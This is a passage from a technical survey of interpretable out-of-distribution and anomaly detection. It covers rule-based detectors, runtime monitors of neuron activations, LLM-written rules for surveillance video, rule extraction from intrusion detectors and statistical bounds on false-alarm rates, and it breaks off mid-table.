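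A broken rule also no longer guarantees a high rank. A blue stop sign that the neural detector scores as normal, with s = 0.95, gets a final score of −2.28. A red one with s = 0.30 gets −2.19, which makes it slightly more suspicious, yet about 30% of in-distribution images have an s that low or lower. Adding rules about other signs also weakens the effect of a broken rule. With ten more rules of weight 3, all satisfied by both stop signs, the rule scores would be −37.29 for the red sign and −32.40 for the blue one. Breaking the stop-sign rule would then move the rule score only 13% of the way to zero, compared with 67% before.

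A negative weight reverses the meaning of a rule. The ordinary yield sign breaks the third rule and has the lowest outlier score in its column, because training gives a negative weight to a rule that in-distribution images break unusually often. Someone who reads the rule without its weight will think it describes traffic signs, but the detector treats breaking it as normal. If the weights of the satisfied rules add up to a negative number, the rule score is positive, and multiplying it by s makes the detector rate unusual-looking images as less likely to be outliers than typical ones.

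### Results on traffic signs

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested both versions on traffic signs and on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs. In the table, the ensemble combines the uncertainty of the concept networks without rules, and the Mahalanobis detector uses a network's internal features. The FPR95 figures make sense only if OOD images are the positive class, so they are false-alarm rates.

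| Detector | Signs: AUROC | Signs: FPR95 | Faces: AUROC | Faces: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 86.17% | 93.76% | 51.06% | 91.64% |
| Weighted rules | 86.16% | 93.76% | 84.13% | 41.63% |
| Ensemble | 99.80% | 0.86% | 83.43% | 43.09% |
| Ensemble and strict rules | 99.85% | 0.48% | 54.46% | 76.55% |
| Ensemble and weighted rules | 99.89% | 0.54% | 90.42% | 24.84% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.23% | 1.85% | 95.12% | 17.77% |
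| Mahalanobis and weighted rules | 99.71% | 1.20% | 96.01% | 14.17% |

Strict rules can give an AUROC of 86% alongside an FPR95 of 94% because they produce only two scores, "consistent" and "inconsistent". If a share h of OOD images and a share f of real signs break a rule, the AUROC is (1 + h − f) / 2. An AUROC of 86.17% therefore means that h is about 72 percentage points higher than f. Since f is below 0.5%, the rules catch about 72% of OOD images with hardly any false alarms. The other 28% have the same score as nearly all the real signs, so the only way to catch 95% of OOD images is to flag everything, which gives an FPR95 of 100%. The reported FPR95 is an average over ten training runs and, it seems, eight sources of OOD images. It would be 93.76% if the rules alone caught 95% of OOD images in 5 of those 80 cases.

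The 28% is surprisingly high. If the three networks answered at random on OOD images, they would produce a valid combination only 2.5% of the time (43 of 1,720 combinations). Their mistakes must therefore often agree, perhaps because something red and roundish in an image pushes all three towards the same sign.

Adding weighted rules to the ensemble reduced the FPR95 from 0.86% to 0.54%, or about three fewer false alarms per 1,000 signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier report that the AUROC gain is statistically significant, but strict rules helped about as much. Weaker detectors gained more. For instance, AUROC rose from 84.1% to 95.0% for a detector that compares an image's internal features with a stored pattern for each class.

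The test images are a bigger limitation than the size of these gains. Rules should be most useful for near OOD inputs, such as signs with the wrong colour or shape. Kirchheim and Ortmeier give the example of a blue stop sign, which ordinary detectors can miss, in a plain-language summary for the ICML conference. But neither their tests nor the earlier tests of LogicOOD on signs included any near OOD inputs. The OOD images were unrelated pictures, such as rooms, landscapes, animals and random noise, and the ensemble already detects nearly all of these far OOD inputs.

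Both detectors can also use examples of OOD images. An extra network learns to separate these from real signs, and an extra rule requires every input to be in-distribution. With this rule, the weighted detector and the ensemble reached an AUROC of 99.95%. However, "this input is not in-distribution" is a poor explanation for an OOD alarm.

### When the networks share an encoder

Running a separate network for each concept takes a lot of computation. It takes less to share one encoder, the part of a network that turns the image into features, and add a small output layer for each concept. Kirchheim and colleagues avoided this design because they suspected that errors on different concepts would then be related. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested it on traffic signs, the AUROC of strict rules fell from 86.2% to 47.7%, slightly worse than chance, and that of weighted rules fell to 53.6%.

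Related mistakes on OOD images can't fully explain the low AUROC, because on their own they could have lowered it only to 50%, even if every OOD image had passed the rules. It was below 50%, so real signs must have broken the rules more often than OOD images did. With the shared encoder, the ensemble alone ranked 99.1% of pairs correctly, and adding strict rules reduced this to 57.0%. A correctly ranked pair can lose its correct ranking only if the strict rules reject the real sign in it, so they must have rejected at least 42% of real signs, compared with under 0.5% when the networks were separate.

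It is unclear why the shared encoder gave such inconsistent answers on real signs, and a better training procedure might fix the problem. The weighted version lowered performance much less, with an AUROC of 98.9% when combined with the ensemble, still slightly below the ensemble alone. Anyone who builds such a detector should measure how often in-distribution images break the rules, which is easy to do with a calibration set.

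### Learned rules about faces

No regulations determine which facial attributes go together, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier wrote a search algorithm to find rules. They chose 14 of CelebA's 40 attributes and generated 702 candidates, each a single attribute or an implication between two. The algorithm goes through the candidates one at a time. It adds each to the current set, retrains the detector and keeps the rule if the AUROC rises by at least one percentage point. To measure the AUROC it needs OOD images, and these were photographs of textures. The search kept five rules:

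- Everyone is young.
- Heavy makeup implies gray hair.
- Lipstick implies gray hair.
- Lipstick implies no beard.
- Not being male implies no beard.

The last two are reasonable generalisations. The second and third are false, since many celebrities wear makeup or lipstick and few have gray hair. The search kept them because they helped separate faces from textures, which a rule can do without being true.

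Suppose that 40% of faces show heavy makeup without gray hair (the figures in this example are invented). This is the only one of the four combinations of the two yes-or-no attributes that breaks the second rule, so a model with no weight on the rule would predict that 25% of images break it. If this is the only rule, the best weight solves 3e^w = 0.60 / 0.40, so w = −0.69. Because the weight is negative, breaking the rule lowers the outlier score, and the detector in effect treats heavy makeup without gray hair as typical of faces.

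Networks trained on faces also produce predictions for photographs of bark or cloth. If they detect makeup without gray hair in only 10% of such OOD images, 90% of the images satisfy the false rule that makeup implies gray hair, compared with 60% of faces. Treating satisfaction of this rule as evidence that an image is OOD then gives an AUROC of 65%. Kirchheim and Ortmeier list the five rules without their weights, so a reader can't tell which ones the detector uses in reverse like this.

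This also casts doubt on the comparison between strict and weighted rules. Kirchheim and Ortmeier expected weights to help because rules about faces have exceptions and CelebA's labels contain errors. But the search selected these rules for the weighted detector, which can reverse a false rule, while a strict detector has to enforce it. The strict detector appears to have used the same five rules. If so, it rejected every face that the network did not classify as young, which would make its AUROC of 51% unsurprising. Strict logic might do better with true rules.

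The result also depended on the OOD images used in the search. Kirchheim and Ortmeier repeated the search with each of their OOD sets and tested the rules on the others. The rules usually improved on the Mahalanobis detector, but those found with random noise did not. When the search accepted any improvement, it kept 40 rules and overfitted. The main gain over Mahalanobis, from 95.1% to 96.0%, is smaller than the standard error of either figure. No test used OOD images of faces, so it is unknown whether any of the five rules would detect an unusual face.

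Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that the search can build in bias against minorities, and give the rule about beards as an example. If a rule is readable, a person can at least notice the problem and reduce its weight.

### Parts and features without rules

Other detectors find human-recognisable properties in images but do not combine them into logical rules. *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) uses PARTICUL, an algorithm that learns a few part detectors from a classifier's last convolutional layer. Each part detector responds to one recurring pattern, such as part of a car. Its confidence is 50% when its strongest match in the image is average for the training data, and falls as the match gets weaker. The image's score is the average confidence of four or six part detectors.

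The user sees where each detector found its best match, next to a training image for reference. Nobody needs to label parts, but the parts have no names. The method also keeps only the strength of the best match, not its position, so a car with a wheel on its roof could score as well as a normal one.

PARTICUL did very well when all the training images were of the same kind of thing. With six detectors trained on birds, its AUROC against cars was 99.1%, compared with 98.8% for the classifier's own confidence. When the training data were Caltech-101, a mixed collection of 101 categories, PARTICUL's AUROC against cars was only 41.0%, compared with 85.3% for the classifier's confidence. This test is somewhat unfair because Caltech-101 also contains cars. Training separate detectors for each class raised PARTICUL's AUROC to 67.0%. Results on distorted images were mixed. For one bird classifier,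 PARTICUL's average confidence increased as the images became more blurred.

A more recent method finds thousands of features and names them automatically. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on several layers of an image classifier in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a long vector of features, only a limited number of which are active for any one image. The detector flags an image if this vector points in a very different direction from the average vector for the predicted class.

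With a transformer trained on ImageNet, the detector averaged an AUROC of 92.4% over eight sets of images from new classes, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven other detectors. On the hardest set, SSB-Hard, its AUROC was only 72.6%, the same as the best alternative. At a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images, it also accepted 83.8% of the SSB-Hard images.

Karmacharya and colleagues name each feature by showing GPT-5.5 the images that activate it most strongly and having it write a short description, such as "white and brown dogs". They then asked GPT-5.5 whether the descriptions of the most active features fitted each of several hundred test images. The descriptions fitted in-distribution images more often than OOD images. They could help a person investigate an alarm, but the same model wrote and judged them, and the outlier score doesn't use them. The transformer's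 autoencoders also keep up to 384 features active at once, which is too many to read. One could write rules over the named features, but this method doesn't produce any. Other methods extract rules directly from hidden activations.

### Rules written by language models

A language model can write rules from descriptions of normal images. Most of this work concerns surveillance video, where the task is to flag anomalous frames. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Follow the Rules*, introduced a system called AnomalyRuler, which works as follows:

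1. A vision-language model describes ten normal frames in words.
2. GPT-4 writes rules for normal behaviour from each description, such as "walking, whether alone or with others". It then writes rules for anomalies by contrast, such as "non-walking movement, such as riding a bicycle".
3. The language model merges the ten sets and keeps the rules that recur, so that one wrong description has little effect.
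4. For each new frame, a smaller language model compares a description with the rules, and gives a decision and a reason.

No step of AnomalyRuler uses examples of anomalies. On ShanghaiTech, a set of campus videos, it had an AUROC of 85.2%, close to the 85.9% of the best method trained on the full normal data. It detected 64.3% of anomalous frames. A language model without the rules detected only 6.2%, because it classified activities such as skateboarding as normal.

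When Yang and colleagues left out the anomaly rules, the AUROC of a simpler version of their method fell by 18.8 points. With only the rule that walking is normal, the language model flagged people walking with umbrellas and missed real anomalies. A few normal frames don't show exactly what counts as "walking", so the language model has to rely on general knowledge. A box avoids this ambiguity because its limits are numbers.

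As with traffic signs, most errors were in recognising what was in the image. On 100 test frames, AnomalyRuler gave both the right decision and the right reason for 83. When the researchers corrected the descriptions by hand, this rose to 99. The full system tries to correct descriptions automatically, using neighbouring frames. If those frames suggest that someone is riding a bicycle, it adds a sentence about a person riding to the current frame's description. The final explanation can therefore mention something that the vision model did not find in that frame.

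Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Cerberus*, also have a language model summarise normal video as rules, about 11 of them for ShanghaiTech. They point out that a scene can satisfy a normal rule and still contain an anomaly, as when people walk on the pavement while someone lies unconscious in the road. Cerberus therefore compares each scene with both the normal rules and 339 general action labels. It takes the five closest rules or labels, adds the similarities of the rules and subtracts those of the labels. A low total triggers an alarm.

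This let the system process about 58 frames per second when 1% of frames were anomalous, roughly 150 times as many as AnomalyRuler, while keeping 97% of AnomalyRuler's AUROC. On ShanghaiTech, however, it caught only 48% of anomalous frames. Asking a language model to list possible anomalies in advance caught only 27%. Cerberus raises an alarm based on similarity between texts, so its rules are not conditions that a scene either meets or breaks. *HyCoVAD* (2025) comes closer to a rule check, giving a language model the frame's description with both lists of rules and asking which rules the scene breaks. The answer is still the language model's judgement, not a logical derivation.

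Rules written by a language model may not describe the training data. *Concept-RuleNet* (2025) reports that a language model without access to any images wrote rules that included objects absent from the training images. It proposes extracting concepts from the training images first and building the rules from those. *LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (2026) has a language model write rules for measurements over time and repeatedly revise them to improve their score on labelled anomalies. Like the search for rules about faces, this method selects rules for how well they separate normal data from known anomalies, so the rules may fail on other kinds of anomaly.

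## Rules drawn from neural networks and black-box detectors

An autoencoder or a one-class support vector machine can fit normal data more closely than a few boxes can, but it produces a score without a reason. An engineer can extract rules from such a model instead of learning them from the data alone. The rules can replace the model, summarise its decisions or monitor its internal activations.

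### Extracting the region that a detector accepts

The obvious approach is to treat the detector's answers as labels and train a decision tree to reproduce them. This works badly for a detector trained only on normal data. It accepts nearly all of that data, so the tree sees hardly any examples of rejection. Li, Li and colleagues, in *Interpreting Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Security via Rule Extraction* (NeurIPS 2023), look for the missing side of the boundary by querying the detector. Their detectors monitor computer networks and estimate how normal each connection is. The method works as follows:

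1. Split the normal training data into groups with a decision tree that uses the detector's scores in place of class labels. If the average score in a group is p, its impurity is 2p(1 − p), and each split reduces impurity as much as possible.
2. In each group, find the smallest box around the connections that the detector accepts.
3. For each feature, place test points on the faces of the box and sample more points just outside. Keep the points with the least normal scores and move outwards in the direction in which the score falls.
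4. When the detector rejects a point, use that point's value as the new limit for the feature. If the score hardly changes during the search, leave the feature without a limit.
5. Accept a connection if it meets the tree's conditions for some group and lies either inside that group's box or within all its new limits.

In an invented example, the normal connections in one group last between 5 and 60 seconds, and the detector starts to reject connections at 75 seconds. The box would flag a 70-second connection that the detector accepts, so the search moves the upper limit to about 75. The split in step 1 matters because a server may handle web pages, email and a database, whose normal connections look quite different. A single box around all three would include the gaps between them.

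Li and colleagues applied the method to four detectors: an autoencoder, a variational autoencoder (which learns a probability distribution), a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest. They used three network traffic datasets. Fidelity is the share of test inputs on which the rules and the detector agree.

| Detector | CIC-IDS2017: fidelity | False alarms | CSE-CIC-IDS2018: fidelity | False alarms | TON-IoT: fidelity | False alarms |
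|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 98.35% | 0.85% | 99.54% | 2.26% | 99.96% | 1.55% |
| Variational autoencoder | 96.20% | 0.56% | 89.62% | 17.32% | 99.95% | 1.69% |
| One-class support vector machine | 92.75% | 0.00% | 99.29% | 2.47% | 95.11% | 1.19% |
| Isolation forest | 100% | 1.57% | 99.47% | 4.17% | 100% | 2.85% |

The rules caught between 94.6% and 100% of the attacks. The paper's text gives 2.85% as the highest false-alarm rate, but its table lists rates of 4.17% and 17.32%. At 17.32%, a million harmless connections would produce about 173,000 false alarms.

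One experiment by Li and colleagues is hard to reconcile with their published method. When they used the plain boxes from step 2 as the rules, fidelity on TON-IoT fell from 98.4% to 6.5%. They conclude that both the tree and the search for better limits improve the rules. But step 5 accepts everything inside the boxes, so the search can only correct the boxes when they wrongly reject a connection. On the same dataset, rules that accepted all traffic had a fidelity of 5% to 7%, so the detectors flagged well over 90% of it. If the experiment used the same test data, the plain boxes must have accepted most of the attacks, and the full method should have accepted them too. Either the data were different or the program doesn't follow the published formula.

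Replacing a detector with rules also has drawbacks that fidelity doesn't measure. The detector's score can rank connections by how unusual they are, and an operator can move its threshold, but the rules give only a yes-or-no result. Each limit applies to a single feature, so the rules can only approximate a slanted or curved boundary. The region they accept may also be open on one side. For example, one of the paper's example rules for normal traffic requires a mean packet size above 101.68, which excludes an attack with a mean of 57.33. The published algorithm gives each feature at most one new limit, so unless the tree supplies an upper limit, the rule would also accept a connection with absurdly large packets.

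Errors in the training data can make the copy much worse. Adding 10% random noise to the data reduced fidelity to the isolation forest from 98.8% to 51.5%, but fidelity to the other three detectors stayed at 96% or above.

The rules can reveal that a detector gets the right answer for a bad reason. Li and colleagues describe a detector that recognises an attack by its internet address because every attack in the recorded data came from one machine. An expert who saw the address in the rule would know not to trust the detector. However, the researchers themselves judged whether their example rules made sense, and no security staff took part in the evaluation.

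An extracted rule set can be far smaller than the thousands of rules in Fu and colleagues' system. *Genos* (2024) extracts fewer than 30 rules from a detector, few enough to run on a network switch, and reports that they caught every type of attack in its test.

### Copying the detector's mistakes

Rules can match a detector with high fidelity even when the detector fits the training distribution poorly. Suppose the invented clinic, whose patients are aged 18 to 90 and take 4 to 40 mg, trains a detector whose boundary is too loose, so it accepts anyone aged 10 or over on a normal dose. A test set has 900 clinic patients, 60 children aged 10 to 17 on normal doses and 40 adults on more than 40 mg.

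| Detector or rules | Fidelity to the detector | OOD patients caught |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's detector | – | 40 of 100 |
| Extracted rule: age 10 to 90 and dose 4 to 40 | 100% | 40 of 100 |
| Box from the training data: age 18 to 90 and dose 4 to 40 | 94% | 100 of 100 |

The extracted rule copies the model perfectly and misses all 60 children. The box from the training data catches them, which is why its fidelity is lower.

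Li and colleagues' results show the same effect. On CIC-IDS2017, the rules for the one-class support vector machine detected every attack without a false alarm, yet their fidelity was only 92.75%. If those figures are right, the detector was wrong whenever it disagreed with the rules. The rules for the isolation forest had a fidelity of 100%, so the detector raised the same false alarms as they did.

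Fidelity also depends on the mix of inputs in the test data. If one connection in 1,000 is an attack, a rule set that accepts everything agrees with a perfect detector 99.9% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for the inputs the detector accepts and those it flags is therefore more informative.

Even if the rules and the detector agree on every test example, they may use different evidence. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is agreement on predictions, from internal fidelity, which is agreement in how the two models reach them. One way to estimate internal fidelity is to compare which features most influence each model's predictions. Internal fidelity is particularly important for OOD detection. If older patients in the training data always weigh more, a rule about weight can reproduce the answers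 of a detector that uses age, but the two will disagree about a heavy child.

### Summarising the outliers afterwards

An analyst with a long list of outliers may only want to know what groups they fall into. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Outlier Summarization*, present a method called STAIR for this. It uses a detector's answers as labels and builds a decision tree in which each branch is a rule describing a group of outliers or normal inputs. Ordinary trees often grow long branches for a small gain in accuracy, so STAIR chooses splits that increase

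Σ nᵣ(1 − entropy of r) / (Σ length of r + M)

where nᵣ is the number of inputs that satisfy rule r. The entropy is 0 if they all have the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly mixed. The length of a rule is the number of features it mentions. M controls how much a longer rule set costs.

In an invented example, the rules have a total length of 3 and the numerator is 800. Splitting a one-feature rule on a second feature gives two rules of length 2, which raises the total length to 6 and the numerator to 850. With M = 0, the value falls from 267 to 142, so the split isn't worthwhile. Once M exceeds 45, the split increases the value. STAIR starts with M at 0 and raises it just enough to allow each new split.

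Wang and colleagues compared total rule lengths on ten datasets at an F1 score of about 0.8. If precision and recall are equal, the rules miss about a fifth of the outliers at that score. CART is a standard decision tree pruned after training, and L-STAIR is a version of STAIR that divides the data into clusters and builds a tree for each.

| Dataset | CART | STAIR | L-STAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PageBlock | 88 | 50 | 25 |
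| Mammography | 65 | 66 | 24 |
| SpamBase | 1,043 | 1,017 | 150 |
| Cover | 4,869 | 4,657 | 402 |

The paper's headline reduction of up to 76% for STAIR is relative to an unpruned tree. Compared with CART, STAIR's reductions were often small, and most of the improvement came from dividing the data into clusters. But L-STAIR's totals leave out the description of the clusters, which depend partly on distance from a centre. A reader can't tell from the rules alone which tree applies to a new input.

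Li and colleagues' method explores the empty space around the data, whereas STAIR only describes the inputs it receives. In Wang and colleagues' toy example with two features, the rule for normal inputs is "x₁ between −2 and 2", and no rule mentions x₂. An input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1,000,000 would count as normal. This is harmless when the rules summarize old results, but it makes them a poor substitute for the detector.

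*Collaborative Streaming Anomaly Detection with Interactive Explanations and Ensemble Consensus* (2026) extends this kind of summary to several detectors that monitor a data stream. One set of rules predicts the detectors' joint anomaly probability from the original features, and another predicts it from their individual scores. A default rule supplies the prediction for any input that matches no other rule, so matching no other rule does not by itself raise an alarm.

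### Stored patterns of active neurons

A classifier's hidden layers can also provide the features for a rule-based check. Layers near the output tend to respond similarly to images of the same class, so an unusual response suggests that an image doesn't belong to the predicted class. In many networks, each neuron's value is either 0 (off) or positive (on).

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons in one layer are on and which are off. For each class, they store the patterns produced by the training images that the network classifies correctly. When the network assigns a new image to that class, a monitor compares the image's pattern with the stored ones and raises a warning if none is similar.

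Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because a layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, far more than any training set can produce. The monitor therefore allows a few differences. If it allows up to two neurons to differ, each stored pattern also covers 820 others.

The results for handwritten digits (MNIST) show the effect of this tolerance. The network misclassified 1.19% of the test images.

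| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Share of flagged images that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |

The monitor flagged about 69% of the network's errors with no tolerance. A tolerance of two neurons reduced this to 16%, but a larger share of the warnings were then correct. All these images were in-distribution, so the middle column gives the false-alarm rates for OOD detection. The experiment did not measure how many OOD images the monitor misses.

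Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a compact graph, which can handle about 200 neurons in practice. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most influence the predicted class.

### Boxes around hidden activations

On-off patterns discard the size of each activation. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the actual values and put boxes around them:

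1. Take the training images of one class that the network classifies correctly, and record the values of all neurons in a chosen layer.
2. Group these values into clusters, since images of one class can produce several kinds of response.
3. Put the smallest possible box around each cluster, and repeat the process for the other classes.
4. For a new image, get the network's prediction and accept it only if the activations lie inside one of the predicted class's boxes.

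In their worked example, the layer has two neurons. For one class, the first ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. If the network assigns an image with activations of 0.02 and 0.45 to this class, the monitor rejects the prediction because the second value is too high. It also rejects the prediction for an image with activations of 0.40 and 0.48, because those values are outside the ranges for the predicted class, even though they are normal for the example's other class.

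Henzinger and colleagues point out that an ordinary confidence threshold is a special case of this method. Requiring a probability of at least 95% amounts to a box with one lower limit on one output. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan show how weak that limit can be in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (2023). Their digit classifier was at least 95% confident that it saw a digit in about 4,000 of 10,000 pictures of clothing. They also point out that checking each neuron separately misses unusual combinations of values, as boxes on raw features do.

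Adding diagonal limits on pairs of neurons would catch some of these combinations. Henzinger and colleagues tried this on one layer for MNIST, but plain boxes on four layers caught more new digits with fewer false alarms. The boxes also took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the diagonal limits.

To simulate OOD inputs, the researchers trained each network on some classes and tested it on all of them. When they trained on five digits and treated the other five as new, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed every false alarm, but they found this figure using the test images. The method needs plenty of data. For traffic signs, with fewer than 1,000 training images per class, they had to use coarser clusters and enlarge the boxes by 10%.

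*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) treats on-off patterns and ranges as versions of one monitor, which divides each neuron's values into intervals. The robust form of this monitor also stores the patterns that small disturbances to the training inputs could produce, so those disturbances don't cause false alarms.

### Counting broken limits

Strict boxes become impractical as the number of neurons grows. Suppose a box encloses 1,000 training images. A new image from the same distribution has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the range for a given neuron. If the neurons are independent, the box rejects about 8% of new in-distribution images with 40 neurons and 63% with 500. Real neurons are not independent, but a similar problem arises.

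Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, instead count how many limits the image breaks in each box for the predicted class, and use the lowest count as its outlier score. In the example with 500 neurons, a new in-distribution image breaks one limit on average, so a threshold of five would rarely cause a false alarm and would still flag an OOD image that breaks 60 limits. The count ignores how far a value exceeds its limit, so an extreme activation adds no more to the score than one just over the limit.

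Their method also covers convolutional layers, in which each channel looks for the same pattern at every position in the image. For each channel, the method records the share of positions where it is active and its lowest and highest values, because checking each position separately would make the monitor sensitive to small movements of an object. To avoid clustering in too many dimensions, the method groups images by the shares alone, then builds the boxes from all the measurements.

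A broken limit such as "neuron 17 is 0.45, but its maximum is 0.39" explains why the monitor raised an alarm but gives no useful information about the image. An engineer can check the calculation, find which neurons often cause alarms and look at the training images inside the nearest box. Frequent alarms can also show that the data have changed and the network needs retraining. A driver or doctor, however, would need to know what neuron 17 detects. Feature names like those Karmacharya and colleagues generated could help, but someone would have to check that each name describes its neuron correctly.

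### The size of a verified explanation

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use rules about a classifier's individual predictions. Their system, VeriX+, looks for a set of pixels that, if kept at their values, guarantee the prediction will stay the same as long as no other pixel changes by more than a fixed amount (5% for MNIST). A neural network verifier proves the guarantee, so it doesn't depend on testing a sample of changes.

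The set is minimal, meaning that the guarantee fails if any one of its pixels is also allowed to change. A smaller set might exist, but finding the smallest would take too long. Wu and colleagues use the number of pixels in the set, which is the explanation's size, as an outlier score. In one example, fixing 137 of 784 pixels guaranteed that the network would classify an image as a "2".

The clinic's logistic regression shows what this score measures. If each feature can change by up to 5% of its training range, a change of 1.8 mg moves z by at most 0.27, and a change of 3.6 years moves it by at most 0.11. The prediction changes when z crosses 0.

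| Patient | z | Features that must stay fixed | Explanation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 60, 25 mg | −0.45 | none | 0 |
| Age 60, 27 mg | −0.15 | dose | 1 |
| Age 60, 58 mg | 4.50 | none | 0 |

Only the patient on 58 mg is OOD, but the patient on 27 mg has the larger explanation. For this classifier, the size of an explanation depends only on how close the patient is to the decision boundary. Being far from the boundary gives an OOD input both a small explanation and a confident prediction.

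Explanation size nevertheless worked well in Wu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and gave it 300 digits, 300 photographs from CIFAR-10 and 300 traffic signs, after cropping the colour images and converting them to greyscale. Explanation size separated the photographs from the digits with an AUROC of 93%, and the signs from the digits with an AUROC of 98%. It outperformed the softmax baseline, which uses the network's highest class probability, on both sets, although the paper shows the baseline's results only in plots. The OOD images were probably closer to the network's decision boundaries than most digits. They were all far OOD, so the experiment doesn't show whether the score would detect an unfamiliar letter or a new style of handwriting.

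A large explanation can also indicate an ordinary mistake. For a second digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. The sizes also depend on training, so a threshold chosen for one network may not suit another. Training the network on deliberately altered images to make it more stable reduced the average for correct predictions to 128 pixels and raised the share of correctly classified digits that needed no fixed pixels from 4% to 52%.

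The calculation is slow even for these tiny networks. The fastest version of VeriX+ averaged 42 seconds per image on the convolutional digit network, so 10,000 images would take almost five days. On a slightly larger traffic-sign network, the average was 251 seconds.

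## What can be proved about a rule set's false alarms and misses

Each VeriX+ proof covers a single prediction. Someone who relies on a rule set wants proofs about the fraction of in-distribution inputs it will flag (false alarms) and the fraction of OOD inputs it will accept (misses). Proofs about false alarms exist, and for a plain box they need very few assumptions. Proofs about misses need assumptions about the OOD data that in-distribution data alone can't confirm.

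### The range bound

Take the ages of n training patients and of one new patient from the same population. Suppose the n + 1 patients are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new patient is then equally likely to have any rank from youngest to oldest, and falls outside the training range only by being the youngest or the oldest of all:

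P(outside the range) = 2 / (n + 1)

The shape of the age distribution doesn't matter, as long as it is continuous. Ties, such as those produced by recording ages in whole years, can only lower the probability.

A box with limits on d features flags a patient who falls outside at least one of the d ranges. The probability of that is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, even if the features are correlated:

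false-alarm rate ≤ 2d / (n + 1)

With 1,999 training patients and ten features, the bound is 20/2,000, or 1%. If the box is trimmed to run from the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest value of each feature, so that one stray three-year-old can't set the minimum age, the bound rises to 5%.

### From an average to one particular box

The 1% is an average over all the training sets the clinic might have drawn. The clinic has only one, and the rate for that set may be higher. A tolerance region is a region built from a sample that contains, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population. It is distribution-free if this guarantee holds for every continuous distribution.

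The simplest example is the range of a single feature in the training data. With n training patients, the probability that more than a share ε of the population falls outside this range equals the probability of getting fewer than two successes in n trials that each succeed with probability ε. The clinic needs 473 training patients to be 95% confident that at most 1% of patients fall outside, but 199 are enough if the share outside only has to average 1% across training samples.

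Learning theory has a standard argument for rectangles that extends this to d features. For each of the 2d sides of the box, mark off the most extreme share ε/2d of the population on that side. If every one of these strips contains a training patient, the box leaves out at most ε in total. A given strip stays empty with probability (1 − ε/2d)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/2d), so the false-alarm rate is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if

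n ≥ (2d/ε) × ln(2d/δ)

For ten features, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that means about 12,000 patients.

A tolerance region gives a tighter bound than the strips. The clinic sets aside the youngest and oldest patients, then those with the lowest and highest doses among the rest, and does the same for each remaining feature. The values that set these patients apart become the limits of a box that lies within the full training box. The probability that more than a share ε of the population falls outside this smaller box equals the probability of fewer than 2d successes in n independent trials, each with success probability ε. About 2,800 patients are then enough, and with 1,999 the clinic can be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is at most 1.4%.

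### Why a searched rule set needs another argument

These proofs work because the method for computing the box's limits from the data is fixed in advance. OverRule instead searches through a huge number of candidate rules and keeps those that perform best on the training data, where their performance is partly due to chance.

In an invented example, 200 combinations of rare conditions each occur in 0.1% of patients, and no patient has two of them. Each combination has a 37% chance of being absent from a training sample of 1,000 patients, so about 74 will be absent. A rule set that excludes those 74 covers every training patient but flags about 7.4% of new ones.

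The usual remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. For one rule set chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its coverage of m training inputs differs from its true coverage by more than ε to 2e^(−2mε²). For N candidates, multiply this by N. Setting the result equal to δ gives

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / 2m )

Oberst and colleagues use the penalties to count the candidate rule sets. The objective they minimize equals exactly 1 for a rule set that accepts everything, so the best rule set's penalties must add up to less than 1. If the penalty per condition, λ₁, is 0.01, the best rule set has fewer than 100 conditions. Each condition must also exclude enough volume to justify its penalty, which limits each rule to seven conditions. With 20 yes-or-no features, the count still allows for about 3 × 10¹⁷⁴ rule sets, but the bound uses only the logarithm of that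 number.

Their Theorem 1 makes two claims about the chosen rule set:

coverage ≥ α − ε_m

cost ≤ q*(α + ε_m) + 2ε_n

where

ε_m = √( [ (1/λ₁) ln(2d) + ⌊1 + log₂(1/λ₁)⌋ ln(1/λ₁) + ln(4/δ) ] / 2m )

Here α is the requested coverage, q*(α) is the lowest cost of any allowed rule set that reaches that coverage, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The term ε_n has the same form as ε_m, with the number of background samples in place of m. The two claims hold together with probability above 1 − 2δ, and the proof gives 1 − δ for the coverage claim alone.

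The theorem assumes independent training inputs, penalties fixed beforehand and yes-or-no features, though Oberst and colleagues regard the restriction to yes-or-no features as a simplification rather than a fundamental limit. The theorem also assumes that the program finds the true minimum, which the beam search and the greedy step don't guarantee, so the claim about cost may fail in practice. The coverage claim is safer because its proof applies to every rule set within the size limits, including a greedy result that stays within them and covers the requested share of the training data.

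With d = 20, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the possible shortfall in coverage depends on λ₁ as follows.

| λ₁ | Conditions allowed in total | ε_m |
|---|---|---|
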